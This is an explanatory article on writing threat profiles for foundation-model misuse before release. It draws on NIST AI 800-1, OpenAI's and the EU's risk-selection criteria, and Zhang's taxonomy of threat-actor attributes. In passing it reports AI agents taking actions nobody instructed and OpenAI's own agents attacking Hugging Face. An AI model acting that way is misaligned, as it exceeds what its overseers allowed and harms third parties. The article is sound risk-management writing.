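# Threat profiles for foundation-model misuse: identifying threat actors and misuse pathways before release

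## What a threat profile is and when it is written

A threat profile describes one way someone could misuse an AI model: who they are, what tasks they would have to complete to cause harm, how much the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. Developers write profiles before they release a model. A finding that the model is "dangerous" gives them little to act on until they can say who could misuse it, how, and who would be harmed. For instance, a model that writes good code might help a lone teenager with a grudge very little but be much more useful to a gang that already knows how to get money out of its victims, so a safeguard designed with the teenager in mind could miss the gang.

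Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and that people can apply to many different tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chat assistants and coding tools. Misuse is the deliberate use of such a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents and harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies published separate guidance for that last case in October 2026, covering AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. The agencies count an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction.

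A threat actor is a person, group or state that might misuse a model. A misuse pathway is the chain of tasks that leads from the actor's intention to the harm. Its bottleneck is the step that most often stops that actor. Two actors on the same pathway can have different bottlenecks, since one may lack money and the other skill.

### The four parts

The four-part structure comes from Practice 1.2 of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Under this practice, a developer identifies one or more threat actors, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task, and the harm that the model could help cause.

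The example is a small, hypothetical criminal group that copies a company's data and demands money to keep it private. The third row of the table contains the kind of first guesses a developer would make before it has any test results.

| Part of the profile | Entry for the criminal group |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A handful of people who want money; some experience of fraud, no specialist hackers, a small budget |
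| Chain of tasks | (1) Choose a company; (2) get into its network; (3) find and copy sensitive files; (4) threaten to publish them and negotiate; (5) collect the money without getting caught |
| Model's relevance to each task | (1) Some: sorting public information; (2) unknown, and the first thing to test; (3) some: searching large numbers of files; (4) high: fluent messages in the victim's language; (5) little |
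| Harm | Lost money and disrupted work at the company; exposure of private data about customers and staff |

For the third row, the developer will later try to measure uplift, the improvement in an actor's performance on a task that comes from using the model.

The second row rightly covers the whole chain, including the tasks the model can't help with. NIST observes that an actor must often complete a series of tasks to harm public safety, that a model helps with only some of them, and that the rest may require physical equipment or a means of distribution. A developer who lists only what the model does well will overrate the danger, because the list omits the tasks at which the actor is likely to fail. The same document's glossary divides a profile into the malicious task, the actor, the ways the actor could use the model, and the mechanism of harm. A developer could cover all four without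 writing down task 5, so the wording of Practice 1.2 is better to work from.

One ability can call for several profiles. NIST's example is the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker can use. A criminal organisation and a nation state might use that ability differently, and NIST treats these uses as distinct profiles. A state that wants to read a company's files for years has no reason to send a ransom demand, so in its profile staying hidden replaces tasks 4 and 5. NIST asks the developer to base its profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and to record how it chose them and why it believes they cover enough of the possible misuse. That belief will always be somewhat uncertain, because people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered.

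### Why NIST wants profiles before training

NIST asks for the list before the developer trains the model. The developer cannot test the model at that stage, and NIST concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. The amount of training data, the computing power and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) give only a rough guide. The developer can therefore study proxy models, which are already deployed and similar enough to the planned model to serve as evidence about it. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks in practice and how well their safeguards hold up, and then judges how far the new model will differ. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, NIST suggests measuring capabilities more often during development and planning for more protection than the developer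 expects to need.

Developers have to make some decisions before there is a model to test. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, one of the safeguards NIST lists, is most naturally done before training begins. Some security decisions also come early. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, NIST advises developers to build it only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk that outsiders gain access. New safeguards may also need research, which takes staff and months. A developer that first considers the use of its model for extortion a week before launch may find that it needs a way to detect this misuse and has no staff available to build one.

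Another argument for writing profiles early is that a developer that chooses its assumed adversary after seeing test results can pick one against whom the results look reassuring. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares early profiles to the pre-analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics write before a randomised trial. Zhang makes the argument most strongly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developer cannot monitor what people do with them or take them back.

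NIST sets developers seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how the organisation manages it. Threat profiles are part of the first objective, but developers use them for most of the later ones. Developers use them to judge whether theft of the model would make misuse more likely, and they record which test tasks they used for each profile. Profiles also help with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance on a task. NIST wants testers to seek that performance and to allow for threat actors who could put in more effort than they did, which is hard to do without some idea of who those actors are. NIST also encourages developers to share what they know about threat profiles with other companies and the public,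 except for classified or highly sensitive details.

Work on the list of threat profiles continues after training starts. NIST asks for a plan for adding profiles as new kinds of misuse are discovered.

### Marginal risk

The guidance applies only to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what actors can already do with existing tools. Criminals already have search engines, ready-made hacking software and older AI models, and NIST points out that these may serve them better than a foundation model would. A new model adds the most risk when it helps with a step that has been holding actors back. If the group in the example can already write convincing threats with a free model, a new model that writes slightly better ones adds little risk. But if the group has always failed to get into company networks and the new model gets it in, the added risk is large, even if the model is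 useless for the other four tasks.

Besides new abilities, NIST considers the risk a model can add by letting an actor work on a larger scale, more often or at lower cost. A group could go from extorting one company a month to extorting ten without learning anything new.

Drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Zhang notes that the comparison requires an agreed baseline of what actors could do without the model, which is often difficult to establish. A developer can also choose a baseline that suits its own interests. If it counts every rival's model as an existing tool, it will find that its own adds little. Each rival can reason the same way, while the tools available to the criminal group keep improving. An assessment of marginal risk is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states its baseline, whether it estimates the difference by expert judgement or by trials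 of people working with and without the model.

### Threat models, thresholds and risk estimates

Developers also use other names for such documents, including "threat model", "threat scenario" and "risk scenario". Zhang describes threat modelling, as AI developers use the term, as a structured process of working out the pathways by which a threat could end in harm. Common examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and a model that automates AI research. The last of these need not involve a malicious person, so "threat model" is a broader term than "threat profile". Zhang mainly criticises pre-release work on misuse for routinely leaving assumptions about the threat actor implicit or specifying them inconsistently. A document with any of these names may describe a pathway and a harm in detail but leave the actor unspecified, so it is safer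 to check for the four parts than to rely on the title.

"Threat model" has an older meaning in software security, where an analyst starts from a system that needs protection, such as a bank's payment service, and works out who might attack it and where it is weak. In a threat profile, the AI model is the attacker's tool and the victim is a third party, such as a company whose files a criminal group copies, which may never have dealt with the developer. Both kinds of analysis apply when somebody tries to steal the model, because the developer must then defend its own systems and also consider the misuse that would follow.

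A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or restrictions. Developers usually publish their thresholds in a frontier safety policy, a document describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A threshold describes only the model, but a threat profile can justify setting it at a given level by showing what a particular actor could do with a model of that ability. One threshold may be based on several profiles, because criminals and states can exploit the same ability differently.

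A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be; NIST defines risk as a composite of the two. NIST's draft makes estimation a separate step, Practice 1.3, in which the developer estimates the risk for each profile in numbers or in words. Keeping the description separate from the estimate is useful because they go out of date at different rates. If companies become better at spotting intruders, the estimate for the criminal group should fall, but the description of the group and its five tasks need not change. To decide what to do about a risk, a developer also needs a risk threshold, which is a stated level of expected harm or probability of harm that the developer or a regulator will not accept.

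### The history and status of AI 800-1

The practice of describing what attackers do step by step comes from cybersecurity. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK catalogues the methods attackers use. A companion framework, MITRE ATLAS, extends the approach to AI systems. Zhang points out that these frameworks were built in retrospect, from observed behaviour. The developer of an unreleased model has no attacks with that model to catalogue, so it has to reason forward from the people who might get hold of the model.

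NIST first tried to turn this into guidance for AI developers in 2024, with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Miller (2024) reported in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that it came out on 26 July, the last day of a 270-day deadline under President Biden's executive order on AI. In the NIST guidance, a profile consisted of the capabilities of concern, the threat actor, and the malicious tasks that the actor might accomplish with the model. NIST placed writing profiles before forecasting what the model would be able to do, and asked developers to define a risk threshold for each profile.

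NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on 15 January 2025 and reported comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST had added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and put more emphasis on marginal risk. It also moved the forecast ahead of the profiles, so that evidence from proxy models could inform them, and added the chain of tasks to the definition. Both of these changes make profiles more useful. It is less clear that dropping the separate risk threshold for each profile was an improvement. Under the first draft, a developer had to state in advance how much risk from, for example, the criminal group it would refuse to accept. Under the second, it maps expected capabilities to safeguards, argues that the safeguards are adequate, and considers the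 risk in light of the organisation's general risk tolerance.

The January 2025 version of AI 800-1 was still a draft as of October 2026. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the consultations, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, has no later entry. A NIST publication list updated on 2 March 2026 has the document under "Current drafts". This is weak evidence alone, because the same heading still covers the July 2024 version and drafts from as far back as 2019. But NIST's list of AI news, which runs to October 2026, has entries for two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, and none for a final AI 800-1 or a replacement.

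The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and is still tasked with developing guidelines. Even a final AI 800-1 would not bind developers, because NIST wrote the guidelines to be voluntary.

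## Choosing which harms to profile

A developer can't profile every harm that a general-purpose model might contribute to. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Zhang cites as a prominent attempt to categorize such harms, collects more than 1,700 risks from the literature. Even a well-staffed developer could test for only a small fraction of these before a release. If a developer leaves a harm off the list to be profiled, the omission is also hard to notice later, because the tests, thresholds and safeguards are all based on that list.

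### Forecasting abilities from proxy models

The choice of harms begins with the forecast from proxy models, Practice 1.1 of NIST's second draft. NIST advises developers to prioritize widely deployed, well-studied proxies, and to record which ones they used and which of the proxies' abilities matter for misuse.

In the extortion example, the biggest unknown was task 2, getting into the company's network. Suppose the developer's previous model got into three of ten practice networks (the numbers here are invented). The new model will have more computing power and more training in coding, so the developer might guess five or six. That guess isn't enough on its own, because whether to write a profile depends on how high the number could plausibly go.

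According to NIST, the degree of uncertainty depends on how the proxy differs from the planned model, how those differences are likely to affect abilities, and how well the proxy was evaluated. For example, if nobody tested the proxy's ability to carry out intrusions, the lack of a worrying result is not evidence that the planned model will lack that ability.

NIST suggests looking at models that are significantly weaker or stronger than the planned one, though it gives no formula for widening a forecast when the proxy is a poor match. A weaker model that people already misuse sets a floor for the forecast, and NIST advises developers to prioritise measuring any risk that such a model presents. A stronger model from a rival gives a rough ceiling. If the rival's model got into eight of the ten networks, the developer should plan for eight. A leading developer will often have no stronger model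 to look at, and it is then safest to assume in the profile that the new model can do the task unless later tests show otherwise. I'd apply the same rule when the new model differs in kind from the proxy, for example because it will operate software by itself and the proxy only answered questions.

Models from other companies can make good proxies for a planned model. Zhang reports that before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on questions about practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A developer planning a similar model could have forecast its score on this test fairly accurately from any of these models. The developer could not have assumed the same for other tests, because NIST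 warns that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about another, even when the two look related.

Developers should update the forecast during training and have it cover the period after launch. NIST suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model, in case they find a misuse that nobody had listed. Users often discover ways to get better performance from a model after launch, and NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests forecasting how performance will rise as the tools around the model improve.

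### Starting from harms, abilities or actors

After forecasting a model's abilities, the developer has to work out which harms they could lead to. One method is to name an unacceptable outcome and work backwards through the events that would have to precede it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework uses this method, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits it as an influence on OpenAI's own selection criteria. Working backwards keeps attention on serious harms and makes the developer less likely to overlook tasks that don't involve AI. But it tends to miss harms that are modest individually. A team asking how hackers might black out a region would probably never think of the extortion group, although a thousand such groups could together do enormous damage. The method also can't identify outcomes that nobody thought to start from.

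Once a team has a proxy forecast, a natural next step is to start from the model's predicted abilities. If the new model will be unusually good at searching large collections of files, the team asks who would abuse that. This is a good way to find unfamiliar kinds of misuse. But a team that begins from test results tends to consider abilities one by one, and NIST's appendix on cyber misuse points out that a combination of abilities could let a model carry out an entire attack by itself. A model with unremarkable scores on each of the extortion group's five tasks could still be able to run the whole extortion. The team will also miss abilities that nobody tested.

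The cyber appendix starts with broad groups of known actors that security specialists already distinguish, such as state-backed hackers and criminals who want money. These profiles describe real people whose methods are on record, but they leave out people who would become attackers only because of the model, and victims whom today's attackers ignore. For the ignored victims, NIST suggests borrowing from the economics of crime. Some targets bring in too little money to justify a skilled hacker's time, and automation could change that. The extortion group might pass over a dental practice today because the job would take a week. If a model cut the work to an hour, dental practices would belong in the profile.

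NIST's appendix moves from actors to damaging scenarios and then to abilities, so a developer who follows it uses all three starting points. I think the first list should start with harms, because severity should decide where scarce testing time goes. The developer should then review the abilities again whenever the forecast changes, and use known actors to check that somebody would want to do what the profile describes.

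### Automation, attainment and accessibility

NIST's cyber appendix describes three ways a model could increase the harm from attacks. Automation lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same resources, because the model does slow work such as gathering public information about a target. Attainment means that more attempts succeed. For example, a model could tailor deceptive emails to each recipient. Such emails may work better than generic ones but take a person longer to write. Accessibility means that more people can attempt an attack, as they could if a model reliably coached beginners through every phase.

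Automation and attainment would both make the extortion group more dangerous. Accessibility would leave that group unchanged but add new groups of people who currently lack the skill to start. A developer that studies only the criminals it has already described will miss this effect, so it also needs at least one profile of someone less capable than those criminals.

Automation deserves particular weight in cyber misuse. NIST notes that once attackers have automated a digital task, they can repeat it almost without limit because nobody has to act in the physical world. Chemical and biological misuse usually requires someone to carry out physical steps.

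NIST also recommends studying major past attacks. Several of the costliest cyberattacks in history were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and NIST takes this as evidence that a model able to help with worms could be very damaging. Developers can get real figures for the harm from past attacks, but only for attacks that were already possible. To look further ahead, NIST suggests wargames in which subject experts play through an attack and the response to it. A wargame can reveal a scenario with no precedent, but its results depend heavily on who takes part, and it provides no evidence of how often the scenario would happen.

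### Selection criteria at OpenAI and in the EU

OpenAI's framework, in its second version of April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the AI ability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests of the ability can closely track the potential for that harm.
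- *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that actor using tools from before advanced AI, such as those available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to prevent it from following.

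The extortion group does not meet the severity criterion, because one company's loss is far below the threshold. The group could still matter to OpenAI as one of many such groups, because the cybersecurity category covers models that remove obstacles to attacks on a large scale. OpenAI handles many lesser harms through other parts of its safety work. A developer that copied only the five criteria would have no reason to profile ordinary crime.

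The fixed date in "net new" is a good idea because it stops the baseline for marginal risk from shifting each time a rival releases a model. But each year, a 2021 baseline becomes less like the alternatives criminals actually have.

I find "measurable" the hardest criterion to defend, because the lack of a test for a harm doesn't make it less likely. OpenAI partly deals with this through its "Research Categories", risks that could be severe but don't yet meet the criteria. They include nuclear and radiological threats, and OpenAI says it is working on threat models and tests for them.

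Persuasion is on neither list, although the first version of the framework had a threshold for it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would manage persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit a California law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. That document sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its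 approach.

The EU code's safety and security chapter has developers search for large-scale risks that could come from the model, using information about the model, similar models and past incidents, and decide which of these count as systemic. Their list also includes four risks regardless of what the search finds: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They then write scenarios for every risk on the list. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), hosted by the research nonprofit METR, does the same, assessing the four and looking for others. I prefer this way of choosing risks to OpenAI's because a developer can't remove an awkward harm by adjusting its own criteria. The open search can also find harms that the code's drafters didn't foresee.

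OpenAI was still organising its compliance document around the same four risks in May 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it proposed nothing new for the five criteria. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, likewise concentrates on containing and reviewing models at each stage of development.

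### The objection that threat modelling is too uncertain

Some commenters on NIST's first draft doubted that developers could forecast misuse well enough for this approach to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the strongest case in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024). It argued that threat modelling and evaluation were so uncertain that the results might not usefully inform decisions, perhaps for the foreseeable future, and could create a false sense of security. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) also wanted NIST to acknowledge the limits of mapping and measuring misuse.

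The two organisations drew opposite conclusions from much the same premise. MIRI thought the uncertainty called for more caution and might make the wide release of powerful models inappropriate. SIIA worried that unrealistic expectations would stifle innovation and expose companies to legal risk, so it asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took a position between them. They wanted developers to validate their evaluations and risk estimates, but advised against making deployment decisions by comparing those estimates with risk thresholds.

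NIST conceded a good deal in its second draft, which describes the whole approach as nascent and best practice as in flux. A footnote adds that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that in those cases the practices mainly help developers make progress. This comes close to what SIIA wanted, although NIST did not mark which practices were unachievable. NIST also added material for developers of open-weight models and for other companies in the supply chain, as SIIA had asked.

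NIST adopted less of what MIRI asked for. MIRI wanted developers to record their capability predictions and how accurate they were. The first draft already asked developers to estimate capabilities before development and measure them afterwards, which would have provided the data for such a record. In the second draft, NIST replaced this with a comparison between past risk assessments and the actual impact of proxy models, where relevant and accessible. Actual impact matters most, but developers will have few cases to learn from and can easily say that the information wasn't accessible, so NIST should have kept the estimates and measurements too. MIRI also complained that NIST warned about false alarms from cheap tests without mentioning that such tests can miss real abilities. The second draft's list of challenges still mentions only false alarms, though its chemical and biological appendix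 tells developers to guard against misses.

OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra suggests the objection has limits. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's assessment changed within weeks, late in development, but cybersecurity had been on its list since at least April 2025, so it already had a threat model and a threshold to test against.

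I take this to mean that a rough forecast is good enough for deciding what to examine, but is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Even extensive testing may not settle that. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Uncertainty about a harm is a reason to add it to the list of profiles, because an unnecessary profile wastes some staff time and perhaps a test, while a missing one may mean that nobody looks for the harm.

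### Judging whether the list covers enough

NIST gives developers no test for adequate coverage. A developer can reasonably start by comparing its list of harms with those of other organisations, such as the EU's four risks and OpenAI's two sets of categories, and writing down a reason for every harm it leaves out. It can then check each known case of misuse of its proxy models against the profiles. For example, the list has a gap if criminals have used last year's model to write fake invoices and no profile mentions fraud.

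Known cases are a biased sample, however, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed. In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology asked NIST to have developers also study misuse that escapes detection at first. Such cases are especially useful for checking coverage, since they may involve actors or methods that the developer wasn't looking for.

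Two teams can also list profiles separately and use the overlap to estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one team lists 12 profiles, the other lists 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed very little. If only 3 are the same, they have found 19 of an estimated 40. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every profile is equally easy to think of. People with similar training won't quite meet either assumption, so the number of missing profiles is probably higher than the estimate.

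Confidence should also vary with the kind of harm. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. A developer can hope to list most of the predictable risks before training, but it may have to wait to list the others until it knows which product will use the model and who will have access.

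The developer can stop adding profiles when a new one would no longer change any test or safeguard. A second extortion group that differs from the first only in the country it works from can share the first group's profile. A group with a paid accomplice inside the victim company needs its own profile, because it can skip the break-in and a safeguard aimed at task 2 would not stop it.

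## Describing the people who might misuse the model

The number of profiles a developer needs depends partly on how much detail it uses to describe the people in them. Most of the descriptions that developers publish are only a few words long. Zhang collected every phrase about who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or CBRN weapons from the frontier safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026.

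Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most specific description. In its July 2024 policy, the company imagines a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could work from this because it specifies skill, time and budget. Microsoft's cyber section refers to a "low-skilled actor" and "a well-resourced and expert actor" but gives no figures for either, so one reader might take "well-resourced" to mean $50,000 and another $50 million. Microsoft is more precise about CBRN weapons, where it ties "expert" to a PhD in a related field and "medium-skilled" to something like a science or engineering education.

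Four of the twelve policies, those of Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, describe no actor. (Zhang's entry for xAI includes the word "terrorists", but with the same page number as in OpenAI's entry just above it, so this is probably a typesetting slip.) Anthropic describes several actors for CBRN weapons but none for cyberattacks, which brings the number of policies without a cyber attacker to five. Even that count is lenient, because it leaves out Meta, whose only cyber entry concerns work that would take a team of human experts a month or more. This measures how hard the task is but does not identify who would attempt it.

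A developer may have fuller profiles that it keeps private. But several of these policies promise realistic tests, and as Zhang points out, nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which actor it should resemble. Outsiders know least about developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have published very little about threat actors even though they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

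### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes describing every actor by the same six attributes, each with tiers that run from least to most capable.

| Attribute | What it covers | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Skill with AI models | S1: writes prompts in existing interfaces; S2: runs and controls their own copy of a model; S3: builds workflows and tools around models; S4: changes a model's parameters; S5: goes beyond what the field thought possible |
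| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Expertise in the harmful activity, without AI | P1: none; P2: knows the concepts and can follow a procedure; P3: some specific expertise, can plan; P4: carries out and troubleshoots the work alone; P5: mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | The people the actor works with | C1: one person, or two to four who share all the work; C2: about 4–12 with an informal leader; C3: 12–30 with defined roles; C4: 30–100 under central command; C5: 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
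| Operational infrastructure (I) | Equipment and access the actor already has | I1: what anyone can get; I2: restricted or institutional access; I3: purpose-built and under the actor's own control; I4: large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | Money available to buy more | F1: under $1,000; F2: $1,000–$50,000; F3: $50,000–$1 million; F4: $1–10 million; F5: over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Duration of the effort, with preparation | T1: under a day; T2: a day to a week; T3: a week to a month; T4: one to six months; T5: over six months |

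A profile takes one tier from each row. Someone who knows nothing about hacking and spends an afternoon and $20 trying to break into a neighbour's email would be [S1, P1, C1, I1, F1, T1]. A developer unsure of a tier can give a range, such as T1–T3.

Magic's description is the most specific in the survey, but it covers only three of the table's six attributes. Three months is T4, and $1 million falls on the boundary between F3 and F4. A talented undergraduate in computer science is perhaps P2 or P3, depending on how much security they have studied. It's unclear whether this person works alone, has special access, or could retrain a model.

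Zhang adapted most of the tiers from existing theories. The knowledge tiers draw on research into how people acquire skills and on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't get from written instructions alone. The organisation tiers follow a typology of terrorist groups that Joshua Kilberg applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Zhang based the money and time tiers on data from real attacks instead.

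### The evidence for the money and time tiers

Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent, then checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The main source is a 2015 study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 and so fall in F1 or F2. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in F3. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $69 million on its chemical weapons programme, which puts it in F5. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because few records of such expensive efforts exist.

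The example for F4 is the ransomware gang Conti, which spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, according to the news report Zhang cites. That figure covers running a criminal business for a year, whereas most of the terrorism figures are for single plots. The tiers are also meant to measure the money an actor has available, and a cell that spent $5,000 might have had ten times as much. The boundaries are still useful as round numbers, but a developer should state whether its figure is per attempt or per year. The difference could easily move the extortion group by a whole tier.

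Money should have its own row partly because people who spend more can get better performance from a model. Zhang cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when testers paid for them to process more text.

Zhang combined two sources to set the time tiers. One is the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, 272 of them with usable dates. Planning took less than a day in about 5% of these and less than three years in 98%. Zhang's figures for the cases in between are inconsistent. Zhang gives the interquartile range (the middle half of the cases) as 20 to about 95 days, but lists the four quartiles as 0–20, 21–95, 96–285 and 286 or more days. If the list is right, the middle half extends to 285 days, and at least a quarter of the plots belong in T5, which starts at six months. If the range is right, only a quarter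 of the plots took longer than about 95 days, and an evaluator could reasonably give less attention to very patient attackers.

For cyberattacks, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intruders stayed for a week or less, 20% for 8 to 30 days, 27% for one to six months, and the rest for longer.

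Zhang acknowledges that these sources cover different phases. The terrorism data covers preparation, while dwell time begins only once the attacker is inside the network. In the extortion example, dwell time would cover finding and copying the files, but not choosing a company or negotiating with it. A group that spends six days in a network might well need a month for the whole scheme. A developer who went by dwell time alone would put that group in T2, but Zhang's definition includes preparation, so the group belongs in T3.

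### RAND's operational capacity levels

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a simpler scale for AI companies that want to protect their models from theft. It ranks operations from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

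| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
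| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state help such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades |

RAND deliberately combined skill, money, staff and access into one scale, on which each level includes the capacities of all lower levels. This suits a company choosing security measures, because a measure that stops a syndicate should also stop an amateur. The scale is less suited to threat profiles. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience. Their budget would place them at OC1, but the time they can spend would place them at OC3 or higher.

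The levels also describe operations, so one group can appear at several of them. Experienced hackers who attack targets at random count as OC1, and a capable group doing low-priority work counts as OC2. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A threat profile should separate them, since an employee who already has access to the files can skip most of the tasks a syndicate would face.

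At least one developer, Google DeepMind, has used RAND's scale in its policy. It judges that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose as serious a threat of model theft as an OC3 group.

### Categories from NIST and others

NIST starts from recognisable kinds of people. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, it separates states from non-state actors and suggests three profiles for the latter:

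- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

For each threat actor, developers can assess scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use AI models. These factors overlap heavily with Zhang's attributes but aren't divided into tiers. NIST thinks detailed profiles are necessary mainly when a model might advance the chemical or biological capabilities available to malicious actors. For other models, a comparison with proxy models is usually enough.

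For cyber misuse, NIST has no equivalent list and relies on the broad groups that security teams already use, which are based on motive and sophistication. Security teams can divide criminals further by goal, such as extorting companies over stolen data or stealing trade secrets, or by whether the criminals build their own tools. NIST also mentions activists, individuals who simply want to cause harm, and groups that sell access to other attackers.

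Zhang summarises two further schemes. The first, STIX 2.1, is a standard format that companies and governments use to exchange information about cyber threats. It has twelve types of actor (such as criminal and terrorist), seven roles (such as sponsor and malware author) and seven levels of sophistication (from "none" to "strategic"). Zhang based the S tiers on these labels, but they are for sorting reports and don't specify how much time or money a tester should allow. The roles could still be useful in describing a group, because a gang that loses its only malware author may have to stop. The second scheme, published in 2024 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separates individuals from groups and rates both on their ability to do AI research, train large models, customise existing ones and do biological research. The centre was studying biological misuse, so its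 scheme would need different skills for extortion.

A developer can use NIST's groups to find candidates and Zhang's attributes to describe them. NIST's short descriptions are easier to recognise and argue about. Assigning a tier to each of Zhang's attributes makes it obvious when somebody has overlooked money or time.

### Zhang's two example profiles

Zhang works through two actors, a radicalised graduate researcher and a small criminal group.

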